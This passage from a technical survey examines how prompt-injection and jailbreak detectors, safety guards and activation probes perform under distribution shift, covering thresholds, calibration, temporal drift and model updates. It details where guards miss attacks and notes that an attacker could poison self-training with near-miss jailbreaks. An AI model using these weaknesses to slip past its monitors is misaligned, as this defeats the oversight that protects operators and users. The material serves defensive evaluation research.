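A feature can also have low retention even though it correctly recognises an attack. If only one dataset contains that kind of attack, the feature will lose weight when the dataset is left out. Mosscap accounts for six of the features that Fomin identified as shortcuts, and it supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. Those features may respond to requests for a secret, or to Mosscap's fixed opening, since every Mosscap prompt begins with the same instructions and password. Retention cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

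When Fomin then removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe, the average AUC on left-out datasets with both labels fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. They are still useful for explaining individual verdicts. When Fomin multiplied each feature's contribution to a score by its retention, the list of the 20 most important features changed for 98% of prompts. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the new lists more helpful.

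### Seven fixes that did not close the gap

Researchers in domain generalisation have developed several methods to stop a model from relying on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven fixes, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Fix | Change on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
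| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they are not strictly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUC. But none is nearly large enough to offset losses like those in the table of single datasets. Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings, and the first method, whose results varied between training runs, might do better with different ones.

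The second fix, which removed directions that identify the dataset, lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions hardly affected accuracy, so the loss came from what the chosen directions contain. They seem to also carry some of the information that separates attacks from harmless text. About 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay in these directions, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a dataset of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

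One would expect a partial overlap if a dataset's style and its attacks are related. For example, instructions hidden in tool output come with the layout of tool output. In that case, a method that removes every trace of the source will also remove some evidence of the attack. More varied data might help, such as harmless tool output alongside the malicious kind, but Fomin did not test this.

### Guards that a tester cannot retrain

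Researchers can't leave a dataset out of training for a guard that someone else has already trained, often on unpublished data. Fomin could therefore compare the Llama probe only with Meta's guards as released. The table shows the share of attacks caught when the probe's threshold is set to match each guard's false positive rate on harmless datasets.

| Classifier | False positives | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
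|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

At matched false positive rates, the probe caught more indirect injections than Llama Guard, but Prompt Guard 2 caught almost twice as many as the probe. Fomin writes that the probe leads both guards, which is wrong for Prompt Guard 2. The comparison may favour Meta's guards, because their training data could include some of these datasets, while the probe never trained on the dataset it was tested on.

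Newly written prompts are the nearest equivalent to a left-out dataset for such guards. Young tested Qwen3Guard-8B this way and found an accuracy of 91.0% on published prompts and 33.8% on new ones. But the two sets differ in their share of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, the published set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. Accuracy on the new set is therefore nearly the same as recall on harmful prompts, while accuracy on the published set also depends substantially on how often the guard passes harmless ones. A guard that catches half of the harmful prompts and passes 95% of the harmless ones in both sets would score 67% on the published set and 53% on the new one.

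This difference explains only a small part of Qwen3Guard's loss. Even if the guard passed every harmless prompt in the published set, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful ones to reach 91.0%. On the new set it caught at most 36%. A tester could find out whether the rest of the loss comes from the guard's familiarity with the published prompts or from the new set being harder by writing more prompts in the same styles as the published ones. If the guard also did much worse on these than on the published ones, familiarity would be the likelier explanation.

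### Three unfamiliar test sets

One unfamiliar source is not enough to choose between classifiers, because the best one can change with the source. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* trained a range of classifiers on 694 prompts from three datasets, then tested them on other prompts from those datasets and on three unfamiliar test sets:

- The broad set combines harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions.
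- The lookalike set combines injection attacks with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore".
- The standard set comes from Qualifire, a dataset of injections and harmless prompts.

The table gives macro F1 scores, averaged over three random divisions of the familiar data.

| Classifier | Familiar | Broad | Lookalike | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
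| Word frequencies and suspicious phrases | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Sentence embeddings and handwritten rules | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

RoBERTa has the best score on familiar data, so a developer who looked only at that data would choose it, but it scores highest on none of the unfamiliar sets. The word-frequency classifier has the lowest score on familiar data and the highest on the lookalike set. Its lead over DeBERTa there is uncertain because both scores varied considerably between the three divisions.

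In the second row, adding a list of suspicious phrases raised the score on familiar data, where such phrases are a sign of an attack. It lowered the score on the lookalike set from 0.81 to 0.62, because the harmless prompts there contain similar wording.

ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier, an existing guard that the researchers did not retrain, was just as uneven. It scored 0.72 on the standard set, close to the best result, but only 0.45 on the lookalike set.

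The broad and lookalike test sets each take their attacks from one source and their harmless prompts from another. If the two sources differ in vocabulary, a classifier can score higher by telling the sources apart, which may be why a simple word-frequency classifier did so well on the lookalike set.

### A detector that passed

Not every classifier does badly on attacks left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives the model. Attackers often spread such an attempt over many similar queries. AdvGuard checks each query separately and also links similar queries within a session into a graph. Once at least 30 queries are connected, a neural network can classify the pattern of links.

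Nayan and colleagues tested this network on four families of attack, including machine-optimised queries and queries from an automated agent. They held out each family in turn, training the network on the other three. It caught 99.9% of the attacks from one held-out family and all the attacks from the others. The average was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

The network might generalise because it receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of the queries. If all four families work by repeatedly rephrasing a query, a family left out of training may produce much the same graph as one included in it.

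In this test, only the harmful prompts came from families left out of training. Nayan and colleagues split a single pool of harmless prompts at random, using 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. The harmless test prompts were new but came from the same source as those used in training. A detector that had only learned to recognize this pool, and flagged everything else as an attack, would also have caught every unfamiliar family without a false alarm.

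To rule this out, a test must also leave out a source of harmless text. In another experiment, Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks with ordinary conversations from three public collections. The complete system, including the check on single queries, still caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless queries. This suggests that the earlier absence of false alarms was partly due to the familiar harmless pool, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

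### Choosing what to leave out

The unit that a tester leaves out determines which kind of change the result describes.

| Left out of training | Still in training | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | Every source | Performance on more text from the same sources |
| One dataset | Often other datasets with similar attacks | Performance on a new source |
| One category of attack | Other categories | Performance on a new kind of attack |
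| One family of attacks, with a shared harmless pool | Other families and the same harmless source | Detection of new attacks among familiar harmless text |
| A harmful and a harmless source together | Neither source | Detection and false alarms when both kinds of text are new |

Fomin compared the second and third rows directly by leaving out whole categories instead of single datasets. The table gives accuracy on each category.

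| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For harmful requests, it matters a great deal whether the test leaves out one dataset or the whole category. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so training on one gives the probe some help with the other, and leaving out both removes that help. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, the probe did almost as well without the whole category, which suggests that it had learned little from the other datasets in the category. Its score on LLMail even rose 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also left out.

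The units also need to be separate. If a developer trains on altered text, all versions of a seed item should be on the same side of the split. Datasets can overlap too, and Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the collection had an exact copy in another dataset. All the copies were harmless, so the measured accuracy on left-out harmless text is probably a little too high. Overlap is harder to see when different teams built their datasets with the same method, and Fomin warns that this makes the gap look smaller than it would be in use.

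An operator can choose which sources to leave out of training based on the change it expects. If the bank has labelled messages from its website, branches and telephone transcripts, and plans to launch a mobile app, it could leave out each channel's messages in turn, both permitted and forbidden. If it plans to let the assistant answer questions about insurance, it would learn more by leaving out one product at a time. A new product may have its own policy, and the bank then has to label the left-out messages by the rules that will apply to them.

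## Confidence scores and thresholds under shift

If the bank launches its mobile app before labelling any messages from it, the guard will run with the threshold that suited the older channels. Suppose permitted messages on the website score between 0.05 and 0.20 and off-topic ones between 0.60 and 0.95, so the bank sets the threshold at 0.30. People type differently in the app, and permitted messages there score between 0.35 and 0.50. Every off-topic message still scores higher than every permitted one, so the AUC is 1 on both channels. But the guard now blocks every permitted message in the app, and will keep doing so until someone raises the threshold to about 0.55.

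AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal this kind of failure.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

A detector trained on office emails shows the same effect in real text. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues built it for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) to find injected instructions that stay dormant until a later event. It scores 15-word windows, starting a new one every five words, and uses the highest score for the whole document. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 5% of harmless Enron emails, then applied it unchanged to other sources. They did this once with all texts cut to 100 words and once with full-length documents.

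| Source | Harmless flagged, 100 words | Median full length | Harmless flagged, full length | AUC, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 3.6% | 200 words | 5.8% | 0.9997 |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 6.3% | 200 words | 9.3% | 0.9997 |
| C4 (web pages) | 6.3% | 212 words | 17.7% | 0.9985 |
| Wikipedia | 8.5% | 979 words | 46.0% | 0.9942 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 5.5% | 6,690 words | 83.9% | 0.9939 |

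The detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in every row, and at 100 words the AUC never fell below 0.9996. Only the false positive rate at full length shows a problem. The chance of a false alarm grows with length, as it does for probes that use the highest token score. If each of $N$ runs of words independently triggers a false alarm with probability $p$, the document's false positive rate is $1-(1-p)^N$.

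Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the increase to length rather than subject matter, which is mostly convincing. The Enron rate implies a $p$ of about 0.16%. At each corpus's median document length, the formula then predicts a false positive rate of 88% for the government reports, close to the observed 83.9%, but only 26% for Wikipedia and 6% for the web pages, which are hardly longer than the emails. Some unusually long pages or the pages' vocabulary could explain the difference between the predicted and observed rates.

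A threshold that depends on length would solve most of this. In a separate test on 2,000-word documents, a threshold of 0.5 flagged all 500 harmless ones, while a better-placed one would have caught 96.8% of the attacks without a single false alarm. To keep the document's false positive rate at $\alpha$, each run of words may trigger an alarm with probability

$$\alpha_{\text{run}} = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$$

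For a target of 5%, this is about one run in 740 for a typical email and one in 26,000 for a typical government report. Estimating rates this low takes a lot of harmless text, so it may be easier to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

Scores can also shift for reasons other than length. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that use the protected model's internals. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples. They set its threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless instructions from Dolly, a tidy collection that people wrote for training language models. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat's real users, depending on the protected model.

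Chance cannot explain a rate of 27%. A 5% threshold based on 200 prompts depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 9%. A 1% threshold would depend on only two prompts, which is far too few.

A very strict threshold can still produce false alarms when the wording of requests changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set one that raised no alarm on 192 harmless replies from each of two language models. On 192 new harmless replies to differently worded requests, the guard flagged 15 from one model and 69 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold had also cut the number of real problems the guard caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

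### Measuring calibration

Operators often treat a score as a probability, for example when they block texts above 0.9 and send those around 0.5 to a person. This works only if the guard is calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the guard's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the label it chose, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

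$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of texts in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of texts. With two labels, confidence can't be lower than 0.5. For 100 messages, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence | Messages | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 (60%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
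| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 40 (80%) | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.12. Most of it comes from the last bin, where the guard's confidence is close to 1 but one in five of its predictions is wrong.

Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all nine guards they tested on twelve benchmarks. The guards' average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for answers; Liu and colleagues consider anything above 10% poor. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. Llama Guard assigned an 82% probability of being unsafe to a message that contained only the word "unsafe".

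Calibration was worse on jailbreak attempts. On a set of them from HarmBench, WildGuard had a high F1 score of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%, compared with 6.3% on HarmBench's plain requests. ECE was generally higher for jailbreak prompts than for the answers to them, perhaps because jailbreaking changes the prompt more than the answer.

### Temperature scaling and other corrections

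Temperature scaling makes an overconfident classifier more cautious without retraining it. It converts the score $p$ to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$ called the temperature, and converts the result back:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a positive constant $T$, which a developer chooses to make the correct labels of a held-out set most probable. With $T = 3$, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.79 and a score of 0.02 becomes 0.21. A score of 0.5 stays the same because its log-odds are zero. Division by $T$ doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so no score crosses 0.5, and every decision at a threshold of 0.5 is the same as before.

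At other thresholds, the operator has to convert the threshold too. For example, a text that scored 0.95 was above a threshold of 0.9. After scaling, the text scores 0.73 and the equivalent threshold is 0.68.

How much temperature scaling helps depends on the data used to fit the temperature. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of a collection of seven benchmarks. This reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applied it to different datasets. The table gives their average ECE for prompts.

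| Guard | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

The two studies tested different models, but a temperature fitted on one kind of text probably works less well on other kinds. A single temperature also cannot correct a guard whose confidence scores are too high on some texts and too low on others.

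Contextual calibration, in the last column, needs no labelled data. It runs the guard on a blank message, then divides each label's probability for a text by that label's probability for the blank message. Unlike temperature scaling, this changes decisions. It is equivalent to moving the threshold from 0.5 to $q$, the unsafe probability that the guard gives the blank message, which is about 0.095 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.005 for WildGuard.

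This explains WildGuard's strange results. With a threshold of 0.005, it flags far more text, so its expected calibration error (ECE) fell almost to zero on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which also contains harmless prompts, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

Retraining can also improve calibration, as Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training did for four of six guards.

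### Confident misses

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied how the error rates and confidence of injection detectors change when the text changes but the threshold does not. The detectors were ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier, both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, and Qwen2.5-7B prompted as a judge. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in deepset, a direct-injection dataset, then applied that threshold to deepset's attacks and to four other test sets.

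| Test set | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 86M | Prompt Guard 2 22M | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Harmful text injected into documents, missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
| Harmless-looking orders injected into documents, missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Jailbreaks, missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words, flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

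The third row covers instructions that change what the model does, such as the language of its reply, but contain nothing harmful. ProtectAI and the Qwen judge missed these attacks for different reasons. ProtectAI's AUC on this set was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. With its threshold reset to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it would have missed 99.3% of the attacks. The Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.91 and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so its threshold was stricter than it needed to be. Biswas attributes the judge's misses purely to the threshold. That is plausible, but the study does not report how many attacks the judge would catch with a new threshold, and an AUC of 0.91 does not guarantee that it would catch many.

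To measure confidence, Biswas defines severity as the average of $1-p$ over the set $M$ of missed attacks, where $p_i$ is the score of attack $i$:

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1-p_i)$$

The miss rate varied from 1% to 97%, but severity was between 0.99 and 1 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it. Biswas concludes that when the detectors miss an attack, they do so with near-certain confidence.

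The thresholds weaken this conclusion. A missed attack must score below the threshold $t$, so its severity can't be lower than $1-t$. For the larger Prompt Guard, $t$ was 0.004, so the severity of any missed attack had to be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this floor and reports that the missed attacks scored, on average, 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold. A factor of two is small for a detector that gives nearly everything a tiny score. The results do show that an application can't read a score of 0.002 as a 99.8% chance that a text is safe.

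Biswas also shows how ECE can hide missed attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard on harmful text in documents, the overall ECE was 0.062, which looks good, but the ECE on the attacks alone was 0.907. Attacks have less effect on the overall ECE when they are rarer. Here they made up only 60 of the 838 texts, so even if the detector had given all of them a score of zero, they could have added no more than 0.072 to the overall figure.

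But the figure for attacks alone is just the average of $1-p$ over all attacks, so it doesn't really measure calibration. A detector that gave every text in this set a score of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated, because 7.2% of the texts are attacks, yet its figure would be 0.928. An operator can get much the same warning from the miss rate and the threshold.

### Which cases to send to a person

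Human review works best if the guard is least confident about the texts it gets wrong. Calibration does not ensure this. A guard that is right 74% of the time and always reports 74% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help reviewers decide which texts to check.

Hu therefore measures calibration and the ranking of errors separately, on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. When the half of the texts with the lowest confidence scores went to a reviewer, the average error rate fell from 26% on all texts to 15% on the remaining half. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking (12.7%), but its error rate on the remaining half was 24.7%. Gemma-2-9B had a higher ECE (16.8%), and its error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. Temperature scaling did not change these error rates, because it keeps the texts in the same order of confidence, so the same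 ones go to the reviewer.

No chatbot operator could have people read half of all messages, and harmful ones are much rarer in ordinary traffic. Hu also did not test unfamiliar kinds of text, where review may help less. Biswas expects review to help least there, because detectors confidently score many missed attacks as safe, but did not test this. Much depends on whether the operator measures doubt by a score's distance from 0.5 or from the threshold. If the threshold is 0.004, a score of 0.002 is far from 0.5 but close to the threshold. Reviewing the texts just below the threshold might catch some of the missed attacks, but reviewers would also have to read many harmless texts.

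Some methods send doubtful cases to review and give a mathematical guarantee on the errors that remain. According to *Available Guardrails* (2026), its guarantees hold only for the distribution on which the developer certified the system. When the share of out-of-scope requests in one test rose to 30%, the precision of the original decision rule fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the new share restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases itself. Concept shift was harder to repair. After a mild concept shift, newly labelled data restored precision only by roughly halving the share of cases decided automatically. After a stronger shift, the system sent every case to review.

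### Reporting detection at a fixed false positive rate

Harmful messages are rare in most applications, so the share of attacks a guard catches at a very low false positive rate is more informative than its AUC.

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on their own training data to detect injections, then compared them with existing detectors on about 24,000 texts from other datasets.

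| Detector | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| PromptShield on FLAN-T5-small | 0.942 | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.960 | 67.3% | 30.8% |
| PromptShield on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

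FLAN-T5-small has a far higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches about a third as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate. InjecGuard catches more attacks than Prompt Guard at a 1% false positive rate but fewer at 0.1%, so a tester should choose the rate the application can tolerate before looking at the results.

The comparison favours the PromptShield models, which were trained on the same four attack templates as much of the test data, although the linking phrases differed. The figures for very low false-alarm rates are also fragile. At 0.05%, the lowest rate in the study, the best model caught 47.5% of attacks. Even if all 24,000 texts had been harmless, that threshold would have been based on only 12 false alarms.

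Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data and write that they should have used separate validation data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) also chooses thresholds on the test data and notes that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. Developers can also make a detector look better by adjusting the threshold for each dataset or by not disclosing it. In *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, Goehausen and Sousa describe both as common faults.

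A test under shift is most useful when it measures the guard on the new text at two thresholds. The first is the threshold chosen on the old data, at which the test measures both the share of attacks caught and the false positive rate. The second is reset to give the target false positive rate on the new text. If the guard catches most attacks after the reset, the operator needs a new threshold. If it still misses most of them, as ProtectAI's classifier did on injected documents, the guard needs retraining or replacing.

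Even an ideal threshold can leave a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* chose a threshold for a fine-tuned DistilBERT encoder using the labels of its most misleading harmless texts, which no operator would have. That threshold kept false alarms on those texts below 10%, but the encoder caught only 78.9% of the attacks.

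## Change over time and its detection in use

After the bank sets a threshold for its mobile app, the way customers and attackers write can change, and the bank may update the protected model. An update matters most for activation probes, because they take that model's activations as input.

Neither change produces an error message. The bank needs correct labels for recent messages to discover that its guard is missing more attacks, and usually nobody labels messages as they arrive. The number of blocked messages is a poor substitute. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are attacks, and the guard blocks 95 of them and 0.1% of the harmless messages, for a total of about 105. If attacks double to 200 and the guard still catches only 95, it again blocks about 105 messages, but it now misses 105 attacks instead of 5.

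### Splitting the data by date

A tester can estimate how quickly a guard goes out of date by training it on the oldest texts in a dated collection and testing it on the later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

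Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared templates and voted on them. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from archived copies of the site and drew ten templates for each day. About half the draws favoured templates with many votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured templates gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They then paired each drawn template with its own harmful request. The daily use of the templates is therefore simulated from real votes, and these 3,000 prompts contain only 76 different templates.

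Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the first month and then left it unchanged. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. This loss is much smaller than most in Fomin's tests on left-out datasets, probably because new templates often resembled older ones. The data also excludes multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks written for a single request and machine-optimised attacks, any of which might change faster.

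### Retraining with and without new labels

Regular retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test period, while one that Piet and colleagues retrained weekly on correctly labelled messages caught 99.7%.

Labelling every message would be far too expensive, so they also tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labels the new messages, and the next detector trains on those labels as if they were correct. Detectors trained this way also caught 99.7%. The method works when change is slow, because last week's detector still catches most of this week's jailbreaks, including some with slightly new wording, and the next detector trains on them.

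The table shows how the result depends on the human labels available at the start.

| Human labels at the start | Later retraining | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | None | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| One month | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | Weekly, own labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | None | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| One week | Weekly, human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
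| One week | Weekly, own labels | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| One week | Monthly, own labels | 96.7% | 95.6% |

After only one week of human labels, self-training helped little or made the detector worse. When a detector misses a jailbreak, it labels the prompt harmless, and the next detector learns to treat such prompts as harmless. Small differences in the table mean little, because Piet and colleagues repeated only their main experiment, in which the unchanged detector's result varied by about two points between runs.

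Retraining on their own labels also worked poorly for weaker classifiers. When Piet and colleagues trained only a final classification layer on top of a frozen Llama model, the detector caught 96.4% of jailbreaks without retraining, 95.6% after retraining on its own labels and 99.9% after retraining on human labels. Retraining the full detector on only the half of the messages it classified with the least confidence saved money but lowered its result from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as with no retraining.

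Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector. An adaptive attacker might exploit self-training by sending many jailbreaks that the detector narrowly misses, so that the detector learns to let them through.

### Attacks unlike the earlier ones

Self-training can't be expected to find attacks that look nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-optimised jailbreak that were absent from the dated collection. It caught 9% of the AutoDAN jailbreaks and 12% of the GCG jailbreaks.

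They therefore built a second system, active monitoring, which tests what a suspected jailbreak does. It works in four steps:

1. A moderation service checks the protected model's answers, and only prompts with a harmful answer go further.
2. A language model separates the harmful request in the prompt from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, into that surrounding text and sends the results to a model.
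4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the surrounding text as a jailbreak.

This method caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. On the dated collection, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It needs no training labels, but it acts only after the model has answered, and the model must generate ten more answers for each suspicious prompt. It therefore suits finding new attacks for analysts to label better than blocking messages.

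### When the protected model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated what might happen to such a classifier after a model update. They took 10,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic, from the Civil Comments dataset. They used a Qwen model to convert each comment into an embedding, a vector $z$ of about 900 to 1,000 numbers, and scaled it to length 1. They then trained a logistic regression, the same kind of simple classifier as a linear probe, on these vectors and froze it.

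To imitate an update, they added random noise $\varepsilon$ to the test embeddings and scaled them back to length 1:

$$z' = \frac{z + \varepsilon}{\lVert z + \varepsilon \rVert}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 without noise and about 0.50, no better than guessing, at $\sigma = 0.028$. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched confidence alone might not have noticed. Sahoo and colleagues report that the classifier made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. (Their other figures, an accuracy of 51.7% and confident errors on 38.4% of all texts, would imply about 80%.)

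The simulation is a weak guide to real updates because the classifier failed after a large change to the embedding. Sahoo and colleagues describe noise with $\sigma = 0.02$ as a change of 2% of the embedding's length, or about one degree. But in their formula, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each dimension. In 896 dimensions, the total length of the noise is about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, which turns the embedding by roughly 31 degrees. At $\sigma = 0.028$, the angle is about 40 degrees.

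Random noise also differs from a model update. A new model version processes every text with the same new weights, so similar texts tend to move in similar ways, and a newly trained probe can learn the new arrangement. Noise drawn separately for each text destroys information that no retraining can recover. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may not reflect real updates. They also tried moving all embeddings in one direction and rotating them, and report an AUC near 0.5 for both. The result for the shared movement is puzzling, because it adds almost the same amount to every score and should hardly change the order of the scores.

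Tests on real successors give more favourable results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes on four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. As its title states, the probes transferred even though the representations had rotated. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tests frozen probes after smaller updates that are also common: quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, and fine-tuning that changes few parameters.

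An operator needs a rule for when to replace a probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale once its AUC falls by at least five points. That rule would miss an update that moves scores past the threshold but keeps their order. The title of *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* refers to this kind of problem.

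A model's activations can change without any update to the model. Many chat systems insert the current date into the hidden text before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B with one date, set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then changed only the date. On the dates that affected the model most, in mid-December and mid-January, the probes missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts instead of 2.4%. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their scores had fallen relative to the thresholds. These figures are averages over layers that the researchers selected after seeing the results. Fixing the date removes the variation, but an assistant that needs to know the date would need a probe tested on many dates.

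Replacing a prompted judge can also leave an application with no valid scores. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate the risk of 100 prompts and limited each reply to 16 tokens. The models used up the limit on hidden reasoning and returned no valid score for any prompt. With a limit of 500 tokens, each model returned valid scores for 99 or 100 prompts. If an application treated an empty reply as "safe", it would pass every attack without reporting a fault.

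An operator can catch most of these problems before an update goes live by running a stored set of labelled texts through the new version. The correct labels do not change with the model, so the texts need no new labelling. This test does not catch problems caused by changes in what people write, because the stored texts predate those changes.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Leong's monitor looks for changes in incoming messages without labels, using only the guard's scores. It works as follows:

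1. Store the scores of the first $w$ messages as a reference, with $w$ set to 100 or 200. The reference stays fixed, because otherwise a slow change would gradually become part of it.
2. Keep a sliding window of the latest $w$ scores. Each new score replaces the oldest.
3. After each message, calculate how far the window differs from the reference.
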